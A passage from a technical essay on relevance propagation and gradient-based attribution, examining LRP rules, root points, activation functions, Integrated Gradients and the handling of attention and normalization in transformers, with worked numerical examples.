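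Proposition 2 is unaffected, because constant roots keep the relevance piecewise affine. The formula in Proposition 3 is incomplete for the z⁺-rule, but the conclusion that the theory allows arbitrary scores still holds, because affine root functions are enough to produce them. Smooth activation functions add higher derivatives even where the roots are constant.

### The root-point test

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots of common rules lie. They used an untrained network with ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each. Its weights were random and none of its biases were positive. For 1000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, they compared the network's gradient at the input with its gradient at the roots.

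They tested LRP-0, the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and the γ-rule with γ = 1. The γ-rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so it lies between LRP-0 (γ = 0) and the z⁺-rule (γ → ∞). The gradient at a root equals the gradient at the input if both are in the same affine region. Every rule produced some roots with a different gradient, and with the γ-rule only 38.70% of roots had the same gradient as the input.

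They also found that the network had the same output at the root as at the input for 13.85% of the γ-rule's roots. Such a root does not explain the output, because moving from the input to the root leaves the output unchanged. However, a neuron with zero relevance has the data point as its root, so if the count included such neurons, they would raise this percentage without indicating a fault in the rule.

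Sixt and Landgraf consider one untrained network sufficient because they only want to disprove a general claim. They expect worse results for deeper networks, which can have many more regions. The percentages do not measure how often roots leave the region in trained networks. Equal gradients are only a necessary condition for two points to be in the same region, because separate regions can have the same gradient. The share of roots in the correct region could therefore be lower than 38.70%.

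A more serious limitation is that the test uses the affine regions of the whole network. It would count the root (0, 0) in the one-layer example as a failure, although that expansion is exact. In deep networks, the training-free model's surrogate is affine on the whole active set, so a root on the neuron's hyperplane is always valid for it. If the network's gradient differs there, the surrogate may model the true relevance poorly, but confirming this requires comparing the two functions.

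Another problem is that the published pseudocode stops at the wrong point unless cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ is 1. It moves from the data point until the neuron's sum has fallen by the relevance Rⱼ, but the sum reaches zero only after falling by the activation aⱼ. If cⱼ is 0.5, the resulting point is halfway to the hyperplane, and if cⱼ is greater than 1, it lies on the inactive side. The scores are the same either way, which is consistent with the close agreement that Sixt and Landgraf found with an existing software package. But if their code follows the pseudocode, some of the points they tested were not the roots from the derivation.

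### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

In 2022, Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek reported results that seemed to contradict the finding that z⁺-heatmaps ignore later layers. They used CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about images of simple geometric objects, in which the correct location of the relevance is known. The z⁺-rule highlighted the objects in the questions particularly well. They suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

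Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original work. They compared 1000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same category, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with heatmaps for a different question. Changing the answer made no visible difference, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects.

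The architecture explains this difference. The network divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and processes all 64 × 64 pairs of positions, adding a representation of the question to each pair. A new question therefore changes the activations in the forward pass. The z⁺-shares depend on these activations, so they can be larger for the relevant object even if the heatmap does not depend on the final layers.

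Both findings can be correct. The benchmark tests whether the relevance is on the right object, and the z⁺-rule passed. The relevant object is the same for "cube" and "sphere", so some similarity between the heatmaps is reasonable. But the heatmap did not show why the network preferred one answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that it would not change if someone altered the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

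### Mixed rules

Many users of LRP now choose a rule for each layer according to its function and position instead of applying one rule to the whole network, a trend described in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). A common combination uses LRP-0 for the fully connected layers near the output and the z⁺-rule or another αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. The resulting heatmaps do change with the class being explained.

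This combination does not keep relevance positive near the output, where LRP-0 passes on negative scores. Each neuron's relevance at the top convolutional layer is then its activation × gradient, so it contains information about the class. Below that layer, the z⁺-matrices begin to converge as before.

When Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16, the heatmaps from mixed rules changed mainly in how strongly each part of the image counted. The fine structure within each part stayed similar. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the upper layers can adjust the brightness of the heatmap in an 8 × 8 grid but can hardly change which details stand out within a cell. Mixed rules did not prevent convergence across the image in ResNet-50, where averaging over all positions before the output gives each position the same gradient, and several convolutions on a 7 × 7 grid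 then mix the positions.

Another remedy is to subtract the other classes' heatmap from the explained class's heatmap. In the example with two neurons per layer, this would reveal the small difference between (0.516, 0.484) and (0.484, 0.516). But this difference shrinks with depth, so in a deep enough network the subtraction would leave little except rounding errors.

### What randomization tests can show

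Randomization tests also have weaknesses. They count low similarity between heatmaps as a success, so a method that returns random noise would pass. The noisy heatmaps of the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 illustrate why lower similarity does not mean a better explanation. Randomizing the weights from the top also leaves the activations of the lower layers unchanged, so any heatmap that uses these activations will probably keep some of the image's structure, even if it depends properly on the upper layers.

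These objections mainly affect conclusions from the weight test. Explaining a different class changes neither the weights nor the activations, and the test with random relevance vectors measures the convergence directly, so both tests still count against the z⁺-rule.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that heatmaps from the z⁺-rule and similar methods represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. It also criticizes earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. This criticism is not entirely fair to the rank-one account, which correctly predicted that DeepLIFT would converge if it lacked the exchange between positive and negative relevance. If the values are not scores, it is also unclear why they should add up to the output.

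### Propagation rules as a game

Sixt and Landgraf found no principled way to choose a rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives several rules without root points by treating the backward pass as a game between two players. The game starts at the output and moves down through the network. At each neuron, a player decides whether to stop and which neuron to visit next, and the turn passes to the opponent when a weight is negative. An input's score comes from how often the game reaches it, with visits counted as positive or negative depending on the player.

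For ReLU networks, the gradient and all αβ-rules correspond to equilibria of such games, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. Deep Taylor decomposition had provided a derivation for the z⁺-rule but not for the general αβ-rule, and the paper claims to provide one.

The user still has to choose a rule, because the game's settings include α and β, which control how much weight the positive and negative paths receive. The small number ε that stabilizes the denominators becomes a payoff for stopping, and a temperature controls how strongly the players concentrate on the most important paths. A temperature of 1 gives the αβ-rules, and other temperatures give other rules. The choice depends on what the user wants from a heatmap, such as precise localization or robustness to noise.

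The game also assigns probabilities to whole paths through the network. Randomizing the weights clearly changed these probabilities, even where the heatmaps looked alike. The paths therefore contained information about the later layers, but summing the paths that end at each pixel removed much of it from the heatmap.

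## Activation functions that are not piecewise linear through zero

For a ReLU unit without a bias, the scores of gradient × input add up to the unit's output. Most other activation functions lack this property. To find out which ones have it, take a single unit with the weighted sum z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, no bias, and an activation function φ. The derivative of the output with respect to input i is wᵢφ′(z), so the scores are

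Rᵢ = xᵢwᵢφ′(z),

and they add up to zφ′(z). The unit therefore conserves relevance if zφ′(z) = φ(z).

### The functions that conserve relevance

Suppose that φ is continuous and that this condition holds for every z, except perhaps at a few kinks where φ has no derivative. The gate ratio φ(z)/z has the derivative

(zφ′(z) − φ(z)) / z²,

which is then zero. A continuous function whose derivative is zero between its kinks is constant, so the gate ratio has one value, p, for all positive z and one value, q, for all negative z:

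φ(z) = pz for z > 0, and φ(z) = qz for z < 0.

Continuity also implies that φ(0) = 0. Conversely, every function of this form meets the condition. ReLU has p = 1 and q = 0, the identity has p = q = 1, and leaky ReLU has p = 1 and a small positive q such as 0.01. Functions of this form are exactly the continuous, positively homogeneous functions of one variable, so if a network uses only these activation functions and has no biases, the whole network conserves relevance. With any other activation function, the errors of different units may cancel for a particular input, but they are not guaranteed to.

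Leaky ReLU conserves relevance, but it can produce negative relevance scores. For example, it outputs −0.01 at z = −1. Conservation requires the scores to sum to this output, so at least one must be negative, whatever the root point.

Hard tanh, which clips z to [−1, 1], and ReLU6, which clips it to [0, 6], are piecewise affine but have kinks away from zero. A Taylor expansion within one piece has no remainder. At z = 8, however, ReLU6 outputs 6 with zero slope, so gradient × input assigns nothing to the inputs and the whole output is in the constant term.

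Expanding around a root does not solve the problem. For an input of 8, expanding ReLU6 around zero with the right-hand slope of 1 gives 8 instead of 6. The remainder is −2 because the slope falls by 1 at the kink at 6, and the input is 2 past the kink. The other roots are the negative inputs, where the slope is zero, so expanding around any of them gives 0.

ReLU6 equals max(0, z) − max(0, z − 6), the difference between two ReLU neurons, the second with a bias of −6. At z = 8, ReLU6 outputs 6 but has zero gradient, so gradient × input omits the entire output, which is the contribution of this bias. A kink away from zero therefore has the same effect as a bias inside the activation function.

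### Output and gradient × input compared

Smooth activation functions meet the condition only if they are linear, so GELU, SiLU, the sigmoid and softplus do not meet it. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is also used as an activation function by itself. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU.

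| Activation function | Output at z = 1 | Gradient × input at z = 1 | Output at z = −1 | Gradient × input at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, q = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 1.083 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.928 | −0.269 | −0.072 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 0.420 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| Sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 | −0.197 |
| Softplus | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |

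At z = 1, gradient × input gives GELU and SiLU too much relevance and the last three functions too little. For GELU and SiLU, the excess follows from the product rule. Both have the form φ(z) = z·g(z), where g is a gate between 0 and 1. The derivative is g(z) + zg′(z), so

zφ′(z) − φ(z) = z²g′(z).

Both gates increase with z, so the excess is positive everywhere except at zero. For GELU at z = −1, the output is −0.159 and the excess is 0.242, so gradient × input is 0.083. The sign flips because GELU has a minimum near z = −0.75. To the left of the minimum, the slope and z are both negative, so their product is positive. SiLU has its minimum near −1.28, so the sign flips only below that point. At z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.238 and gradient × input is 0.182.

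For tanh, the error of gradient × input grows as the function flattens out. At z = 3 the output is 0.995, but the slope is so small that gradient × input gives only 0.030.

### Curvature, missing roots and negative activations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe gradient × input as a first-order approximation of the difference f(x) − f(0), with the all-zero input as an implicit reference. The scores can therefore miss the output for two reasons. The function may not be zero at the reference, and it may curve between the reference and the data. For a single unit, one can separate the two. The derivative of zφ′(z) − φ(z) is zφ″(z), and integrating it from 0 gives

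zφ′(z) − φ(z) = −φ(0) + ∫₀ᶻ sφ″(s) ds.

For softplus at z = 1, the first term is −0.693 and the integral is 0.111, so gradient × input is 0.582 less than the function's output. Tanh, GELU and SiLU are zero at zero, so their errors come only from the integral.

Expanding at a root instead of at the data does not remove the curvature. At the root z = 0, tanh has a slope of 1 and GELU and SiLU have slopes of ½. For z = 1, the expansions therefore give 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while the outputs are 0.762, 0.841 and 0.731. The remainder of an expansion at z̃ is

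ε = ∫ (z − s)φ″(s) ds, taken from z̃ to z.

This is the smooth version of the formula for kinks. Each small change in slope, φ″(s)ds, applies over the distance z − s from s to the data point at z.

Sigmoid and softplus have no root, because their outputs are always positive. One can expand them where the output is close to zero, but the slope there is close to zero too. For softplus at z = 1, an expansion at −5 has a zero-order term of 0.007 and a first-order term of 0.040, so nearly all of the output of 1.313 is in the remainder. The first-order term, which is the part assigned to the inputs, is largest at z̃ = −0.567, where it is 0.567, less than half the output.

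Subtracting an activation function's value at zero gives the function a root there. For example, σ(z) − ½ = ½·tanh(z/2), which is zero at z = 0. The scores then represent how the output differs from its value at z = 0, and curvature is the only remaining source of error.

Negative activations cause a different problem in the layer above. The derivation of the z⁺-rule assumes inputs that are zero or positive, but GELU, SiLU, tanh and leaky ReLU can all output negative numbers. If a neuron with weights of 1 receives the GELU outputs 0.841 and −0.159, the rule gives them shares of about 1.23 and −0.23 of the neuron's relevance. If the second weight is 5, the shares are about 17.5 and −16.5. The shares still add up to 1 in both cases, but one of them is negative.

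One remedy is to select inputs with a positive contribution xᵢwᵢ instead of those with a positive weight, as Higgs and colleagues do when they define the αβ-rule. The Taylor derivation still works for a ReLU neuron whose bias is zero or negative. Shrinking the selected inputs to zero leaves a sum with no positive terms, so the segment between the original and shrunken inputs contains a root, and all the shares are zero or positive. The inputs only move towards zero, so they stay within the range of the activation functions discussed below.

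However, the rule can now assign positive relevance to a neuron with a negative activation if its weight is also negative. The factor cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ is then negative, but the training-free model requires it to be positive. The rule also hides opposing contributions, which, as Higgs and colleagues point out, often have a physical meaning when a network predicts a quantity such as temperature.

### The nearest root of a smooth function

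Montavon and colleagues stated in 2015, without giving the proof, that the nearest root of a continuously differentiable function produces no negative scores. The proof is short. Let f(x) be positive and let x̃ be the nearest root. Moving along the surface f = 0 cannot bring x̃ closer to x, so the line from x̃ to x is perpendicular to the surface. If the gradient at x̃ is not zero, it is perpendicular to the surface too, which means that x − x̃ = λ∇f(x̃) for some number λ. The scores are

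Rᵢ = λ · (∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃))²,

so they all have the sign of λ. Every point between x̃ and x is closer to x than x̃ is, so none of them is a root, and f is positive on the whole segment. The function therefore cannot decrease as one leaves x̃ in the direction of x, and λ must be positive. If the gradient at x̃ is zero, all the scores are zero.

For a single affine neuron, these scores match those of the w²-rule. For curved functions, they need not add up to f(x). For example, f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 equals 3 at (1.2, 1.6). The nearest root is (0.6, 0.8), where the gradient is (1.2, 1.6). The scores are 0.72 and 1.28, which are both positive but add up to only 2, leaving a remainder of 1.

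The function f(x) = x² is an even clearer case. At x = 3 its value is 9, but its only root is 0, where the slope is zero, so the score is 0 and the remainder is 9. This satisfies the claim about signs, since zero is not negative, but it attributes none of the output to the input. Gradient × input errs in the other direction, giving 18, twice the output.

The second example is more typical of the 2015 framework than the first, because the framework assumes that the function is never negative, and a smooth function that is never negative has a slope of zero at every root. The search for a root can be stopped early, as Montavon and colleagues did in their experiment. The argument about signs also applies to the nearest point with any lower positive output. For x² at x = 3, the output is 9, and it falls to a tenth of that, 0.9, at x = 0.949. Expanding there gives a score of 3.89, less than half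 of the original output, and a remainder of 4.21.

### Softplus as it approaches ReLU

A sharper version of softplus, log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, approaches ReLU as k grows. The next table shows this at z = 1, where ReLU outputs 1.

| k | Output | Gradient × input | Remainder of an expansion at z = −1 | Second derivative at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.75 |
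| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 |

As k increases, the error of gradient × input falls to zero quickly at z = 1 and more slowly at z = 0, where it is largest and equals 0.693/k. The second derivative at zero is k/4, which grows without limit, but the area under the second derivative stays at 1 because the slope always rises from 0 to 1. This rise takes place over a smaller and smaller interval and, in the limit, becomes the kink of the ReLU.

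An expansion on the other side of zero from the input therefore becomes less accurate as the function approaches ReLU. With k = 10, the expansion at −1 misses almost all of the output, as it does for ReLU. Smoothing makes distant expansion points usable only if it is strong enough to change the function noticeably.

Sixt and Landgraf consider softplus as a way to escape the small affine regions of ReLU networks. Because softplus is analytic, it equals its full Taylor series near every point. They suggest that one could therefore choose any root point, although a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms. This is too optimistic for softplus, because its Taylor series at a point t converges only up to a distance of √(t² + π²/k²). With k = 1, a series at zero diverges for |z| > π. As k grows, the distance shrinks to |t|, the distance from t to the kink, so the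 boundary of the affine region becomes the limit on convergence. GELU's Taylor series converges everywhere, but a good approximation may still need many terms.

### Proposition 4: derivatives of increasing order

The main obstacle that Sixt and Landgraf see is what happens when one repeats the expansion layer by layer. Consider a network with one neuron per layer. Let R(a) be the relevance of the upper neuron as a function of the activation a below it, and let r(a) be the root, which may move with a. The lower neuron receives

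Q(a) = R′(r(a)) · (a − r(a)).

The next expansion needs the slope of Q, which the product rule and the chain rule give as

Q′(a) = R′(r)(1 − r′) + R″(r) · r′ · (a − r).

With a smooth activation function, the last term generally remains, so the next layer's scores depend on a second derivative. The following step differentiates this expression again, which introduces a third derivative. According to Proposition 4, each Taylor expansion adds another such derivative, so a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n.

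The last term also contains r′, the movement of the root. If the root is fixed, the term is zero even for a smooth function, because the slope there is constant. For networks other than ReLU networks, the higher-order terms are nonzero only if the roots move, as they do under the w²- and z⁺-rules. Sixt and Landgraf omit this condition in their proof. With fixed roots, the scores contain a product of the slopes at the roots, and curvature still leaves a remainder at each step.

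Sixt and Landgraf do not estimate how large the accumulated derivatives are and call their behavior unclear. For softplus, the derivative of order m is kᵐ⁻¹ times as large in the sharper version as in the ordinary one at corresponding points. At zero, the fourth derivative is −0.125 for k = 1 and −125 for k = 10. Far from zero, all derivatives from the second onwards become negligible. The problem is therefore concentrated in neurons close to their threshold, and it gets worse as the activation function approaches ReLU.

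### Slopes that restore the sum

Most repairs keep the backward pass of gradient × input but replace φ′(z) with another factor. For a single unit without a bias, the choice of factor determines the total that reaches the inputs:

| Method | Factor in place of φ′(z) | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gate ratio | φ(z)/z | φ(z) |
| DeepLIFT, with the sum z₀ on the reference input | (φ(z) − φ(z₀))/(z − z₀) | φ(z) − φ(z₀) |
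| Soft gate with temperature τ | g(z/τ) | z·g(z/τ) |

The gate ratio is the factor that Ancona and colleagues found in LRP-0. It conserves the output of any activation function, and if φ(0) = 0, it equals the function's average slope between 0 and z. For tanh at z = 1, this average is 0.762, which lies between the slopes at the root (1) and at the data point (0.42). Tanh has this slope at some point between 0 and 1, but that point is not a root. The gate ratio therefore gives the correct sum but does not come from a first-order Taylor expansion at a root.

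If an activation function is not zero at zero, its gate ratio has no limit as z approaches zero. For example, a sigmoid unit with input terms of 2 and −1.99 has a sum of 0.01 and an output of 0.5025. Dividing the output by the sum gives a gate ratio of 50.25, so the two terms receive contributions of 100.5 and about −100. Biases need separate treatment because the gate ratio also assigns them a share of the output.

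DeepLIFT avoids both problems by explaining the change from a reference input. Its factor is the average slope between z₀ and z, which cannot exceed the function's steepest slope (¼ for the sigmoid). Biases cancel because they are the same for the input and the reference. But the scores depend on the reference, and they add up to the change in the output rather than the output itself.

Integrated Gradients takes the average over the whole network instead of over each unit. With a baseline x′, the score of input i is

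Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integrands, summed over all inputs, give the rate at which f changes along the path, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) whatever the curvature of f. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou applied the same idea to wage differences.

For a single unit, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree. In deeper networks they differ, because the average of a product of slopes is not the product of their averages. For example, the network f = tanh(tanh(x₁) + x₂) outputs 0.995 at (2, 2):

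| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| Taylor expansion at the origin | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gate ratio, or DeepLIFT with a zero reference | 0.324 | 0.671 | 0.995 |
| Integrated Gradients from the origin | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.995 |

The second row has no zero-order term because the origin is a root, but its remainder is −3.005. The scores in each of the last two rows sum to the output, yet the two rows differ by more than a tenth of it. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a larger score because most of the output arises early on the path, where the inner tanh has hardly begun to flatten. The gate ratio uses only the final state, where the inner tanh outputs 0.964 for an input of 2.

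Integrated Gradients needs many gradient evaluations and a baseline, which can be hard to choose. Higgs and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables, often used to study weather prediction. Because its all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits, they used the average state as the baseline, but they note that a forecasting model might need a seasonal average or a reference forecast instead. Even when the baseline and the input are both realistic, the straight path between them can pass through states that make no physical sense.

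Another approach is a local Taylor expansion of the nonlinear unit, like the one Binder and others proposed for normalization layers in 2016. Suppose such a rule divides relevance in proportion to the first-order terms, which are wᵢφ′(z)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) for an ordinary activation function. The factor φ′(z) is the same for every input, so it cancels from the shares. If the expansion point is the origin, the shares are xᵢwᵢ/z, as in LRP-0. The curvature of φ then does not affect the shares, and the sum is correct because of the rescaling, not because the expansion is exact. A local expansion can change the shares only if a unit combines several inputs nonlinearly, as normalization does.

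### Soft gates

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also arrive at the gate ratio in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. They treat each layer as an input-dependent matrix and apply its transpose in the backward pass, without differentiating the matrix. An activation function z·g(z) then contributes only its gate g(z), which is Φ(z) for GELU and σ(z) for SiLU. This omits the derivative's other term, zg′(z), which causes the excess relevance. They call the result of this backward pass a pullback. In a network without biases, the elementwise product of the pullback and the input sums to the output.

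In a network with biases, the gate depends on the bias, but the bias receives no score. If a GELU unit's input sum is z = 1, with 0.5 from the inputs and 0.5 from the bias, the inputs receive half of the unit's output of 0.841. Satkiewicz and colleagues defend this by arguing that a bias only helps to select which input directions count and has no direction of its own. That is a reason to leave biases out of a heatmap, but the scores then no longer add up to the output.

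For ReLU, the pullback is the ordinary gradient. To get a different result, Satkiewicz and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 gate with Φ(z/τ) in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. They reason that if small changes to the input make z vary normally around its current value with standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the neuron is active. Multiplying these probabilities across the network gives the average gradient only if the neurons vary independently.

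This softening breaks conservation even without biases. With τ = 0.6, the value used for ReLU, a neuron at z = 0.3 outputs 0.3, but the scores of its inputs add up to 0.207. At z = −0.3 it outputs 0, but the scores add up to −0.093. At z = 3 the soft gate is almost exactly 1, so the difference is negligible. The method therefore mainly affects neurons near their threshold, where small changes to the input can switch the gradient on or off.

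Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods. They tested the change on 1000 ImageNet images, using two convolutional ReLU networks (ResNet-50 and VGG11) and an image transformer (PVT). Across five metrics, pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, with no clear difference in the other 7. One metric, infidelity, measures how much the output change predicted by an explanation differs from the actual change when the image is altered. Average infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0 for ResNet-50 and from 8.9 to 6.3 for PVT.

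In the two ReLU networks, the entire improvement comes from the softening, because without it the pullback equals the gradient. The explanations therefore scored better with a backward pass that no longer conserves relevance. PVT kept its original gates, but the method also changes how its backward pass treats attention and normalization, so the test does not isolate the effect of the activation function. Its results were less consistent, with improvements in 13 of 20 comparisons. None of the metrics measures whether the relevance scores add up to the output.

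## Transformers: products, softmax and normalization (2022–2026)

The activation functions in the previous section each take a single number. Transformers also contain layers that multiply or divide quantities that each depend on the input.

A transformer represents each word or word fragment of a text, called a token, as a list of numbers, its embedding. The layers that update these embeddings contain several operations that are not piecewise affine:

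- An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens. It multiplies a query, computed from one token, with a key computed from each token, which gives a logit sᵢ for every token i. The softmax function turns the logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values.
- A normalization layer divides an embedding by a measure of its size. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the numbers. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation.
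- A gated layer computes two weighted sums of the embedding, applies an activation function to one of them and multiplies the results. In SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama 3 models use, the activation function is SiLU.

### Products and normalization

Gradient × input gives each factor of a product uv the score uv, because the derivative with respect to u is v and the derivative with respect to v is u. For u = 2 and v = 3, the scores add up to 12, although the product is 6. Euler's theorem gives the general rule that if multiplying the input by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, the scores add up to k times the output. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, and a product of two factors has k = 2. In a SwiGLU unit where both weighted sums are 1, the output is 0.731 but the scores add up to 1.659, which is more than double because SiLU adds its own excess to the double counting.

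The first-order Taylor expansion of the product uv at (ũ, ṽ) has the remainder (u − ũ)(v − ṽ). At a root, one factor is zero, so the expansion is exact only if the other factor has its actual value. For u = 2 and v = 3, the expansion is exact only at the roots (0, 3), which assigns all 6 to u, and (2, 0), which assigns all 6 to v. At (0, 0), both slopes are zero and the whole output is in the remainder. Integrated Gradients from the origin assigns 3 to each factor, which no exact expansion at a root does.

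For normalization, k is zero because doubling an embedding does not change its normalized version, so the gradient × input scores add up to zero. For example, 1 and 7 have a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm turns them into 0.2 and 1.4. If the next layer adds these, the output is 1.6, but the scores are 0.168 and −0.168. The larger number gets a negative score because increasing it would raise the divisor proportionally more than the sum.

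In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant δ to the variance before taking the square root. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total relevance below the layer is then

δ / (δ + variance)

times the total above it. With δ = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only about one hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through.

Expanding just off the origin works for ReLU networks without biases but not here, because the example's output stays at 1.6 all the way from the data to the origin. Roots exist where the two numbers cancel, but expanding at a root whose root mean square is r̃ gives (x₁ + x₂)/r̃, which is exact only if r̃ is 5, as for the data. The nearest root, (−3, 3), gives 2.67 instead of 1.6, while (−5, 5) gives scores of 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6.

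### Softmax and the attention head

Softmax is curved, and it has no root because attention weights are always positive. For two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the weight of the first token is 0.881, but gradient × input gives only 0.210.

Ali and colleagues also analyze the attention head as a whole. Let x be the embeddings that the head averages, x′ the embeddings that supply the queries, and yⱼ the head's output for query j. Gradient × input then satisfies

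Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(s, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ,

where Covⱼ(s, x) is the covariance between the logits and the embeddings, calculated with the attention weights of query j as probabilities. Since the logits are computed from the embeddings, this covariance is unlikely to be zero. The factor 2 arises because a logit is the product of a query and a key, so its contribution counts once for each.

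They assume for this formula that the logits and embeddings have weighted averages of zero. This is unnecessary, because the two extra terms in their general formula both equal the covariance whatever the averages are.

For example, suppose that two tokens have the one-number embeddings 2 and 0, which also serve as their keys and values, and that the query is 1. The logits are then 2 and 0, the output is 1.762 and the covariance is 0.420. The scores add up to 1.762 + 2 × 0.420 = 2.602, an error of about 48% of the output.

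### Freezing attention weights and normalization factors

Ali and colleagues propose freezing the attention weights and the normalization factor, which means treating them as constants during the backward pass. The attention head then becomes a linear layer with the weights pᵢⱼ, and the basic LRP rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ).

LayerNorm becomes a subtraction of the mean followed by multiplication by a constant, which is also linear. In software, one stops the gradient from passing through the frozen factors and then calculates gradient × input as usual, without special rules. In the normalization example, the scores become 0.2 and 1.4, which add up to 1.6.

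In the product example, freezing u is the same as expanding at the root (2, 0), so expanding an attention head in its weights and values is exact. In a transformer, however, the keys and values come from the same embeddings, and there may be no embedding that makes a value zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A root in the weights and values therefore may not correspond to any input. The frozen scores are exact for a surrogate model with fixed attention weights, not for the transformer itself.

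Under this rule, the queries receive no relevance through the attention weights. A token receives relevance only for the information the head copies from it, not for its effect on those weights.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output on two transformers, one for the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) and one for handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches. The sum followed the output closely with freezing but not with ordinary gradient × input, which made the two almost anticorrelated for the digits. They attributed the small errors that remained with freezing to biases. Activation functions may have contributed too, since the method kept their ordinary gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation functions outside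 the attention blocks. It uses the identity rule for them, which passes relevance through unchanged and has the same effect as the gate ratio.

They also tested the rankings on nine datasets of texts, molecules and digits. Starting from an empty input, they added the tokens or graph nodes from most to least relevant and measured the average probability of the correct class. A higher average means the most relevant parts were enough for the prediction.

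| Method | SST-2 | BACE (molecules) | Mean of the nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| Normalization frozen | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.783 |

Freezing both the attention weights and normalization gave the best result on every dataset, including in a second test that removed the least relevant parts first. Most of the improvement came from freezing normalization. Freezing only the attention weights slightly lowered the score on two datasets. This agrees with the theory, since normalization removes nearly all the relevance, while attention distorts only part of it.

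### The AttnLRP rules

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to the attention weights that the earlier method froze. If a head's output is Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, each term gets a share of the relevance in proportion to its size, and the product rule splits that share equally between the weight pᵢ and the value vᵢ. The same rule later splits the logits' relevance between queries and keys.

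One can derive the half from a Taylor expansion at the data point. This expansion has no remainder, but the zero-order term is the entire output. Collecting everything that does not multiply the input into a constant gives

f(x) = J·x + b̃,

where J is the gradient and J·x is the sum of gradient × input. For the product of 2 and 3, J·x is 12 and the constant b̃ is −6. Dividing the −6 equally between the factors changes their scores from 6 and 6 to 3 and 3. The rule is therefore conservative, but only because it redistributes the constant.

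For the softmax function, the derivative of pₖ with respect to sᵢ is −pₖpᵢ if i and k differ, and pₖ(1 − pₖ) if they are the same. Let Aₖ be the relevance of the attention weight pₖ. Dividing Aₖ in proportion to the terms of J·s and the constant, and then adding up what each logit receives, gives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (Aᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ Aₖ).

The constant also receives a share, which AttnLRP does not pass on. Let s̄ be the average logit weighted by the attention weights. The terms of J·s add up to pₖ(sₖ − s̄), so the logits receive the fraction sₖ − s̄ of Aₖ, and the constant receives the remaining 1 − (sₖ − s̄). With logits of 2 and 0, s̄ is 1.762, so the first attention weight passes 24% of its relevance to the logits and the rest to the constant. If all logits are equal, the total passed to the logits is zero.

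*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as conserving relevance locally. This is correct for products, but it holds for softmax only if one counts the constant.

The softmax rule also gives different results when the same constant is added to every logit, even though this leaves the attention weights unchanged. With 10 added to both logits, the relevance they receive from the first weight changes from 24% and 0% to 143% and −119%, though the total is still 24%.

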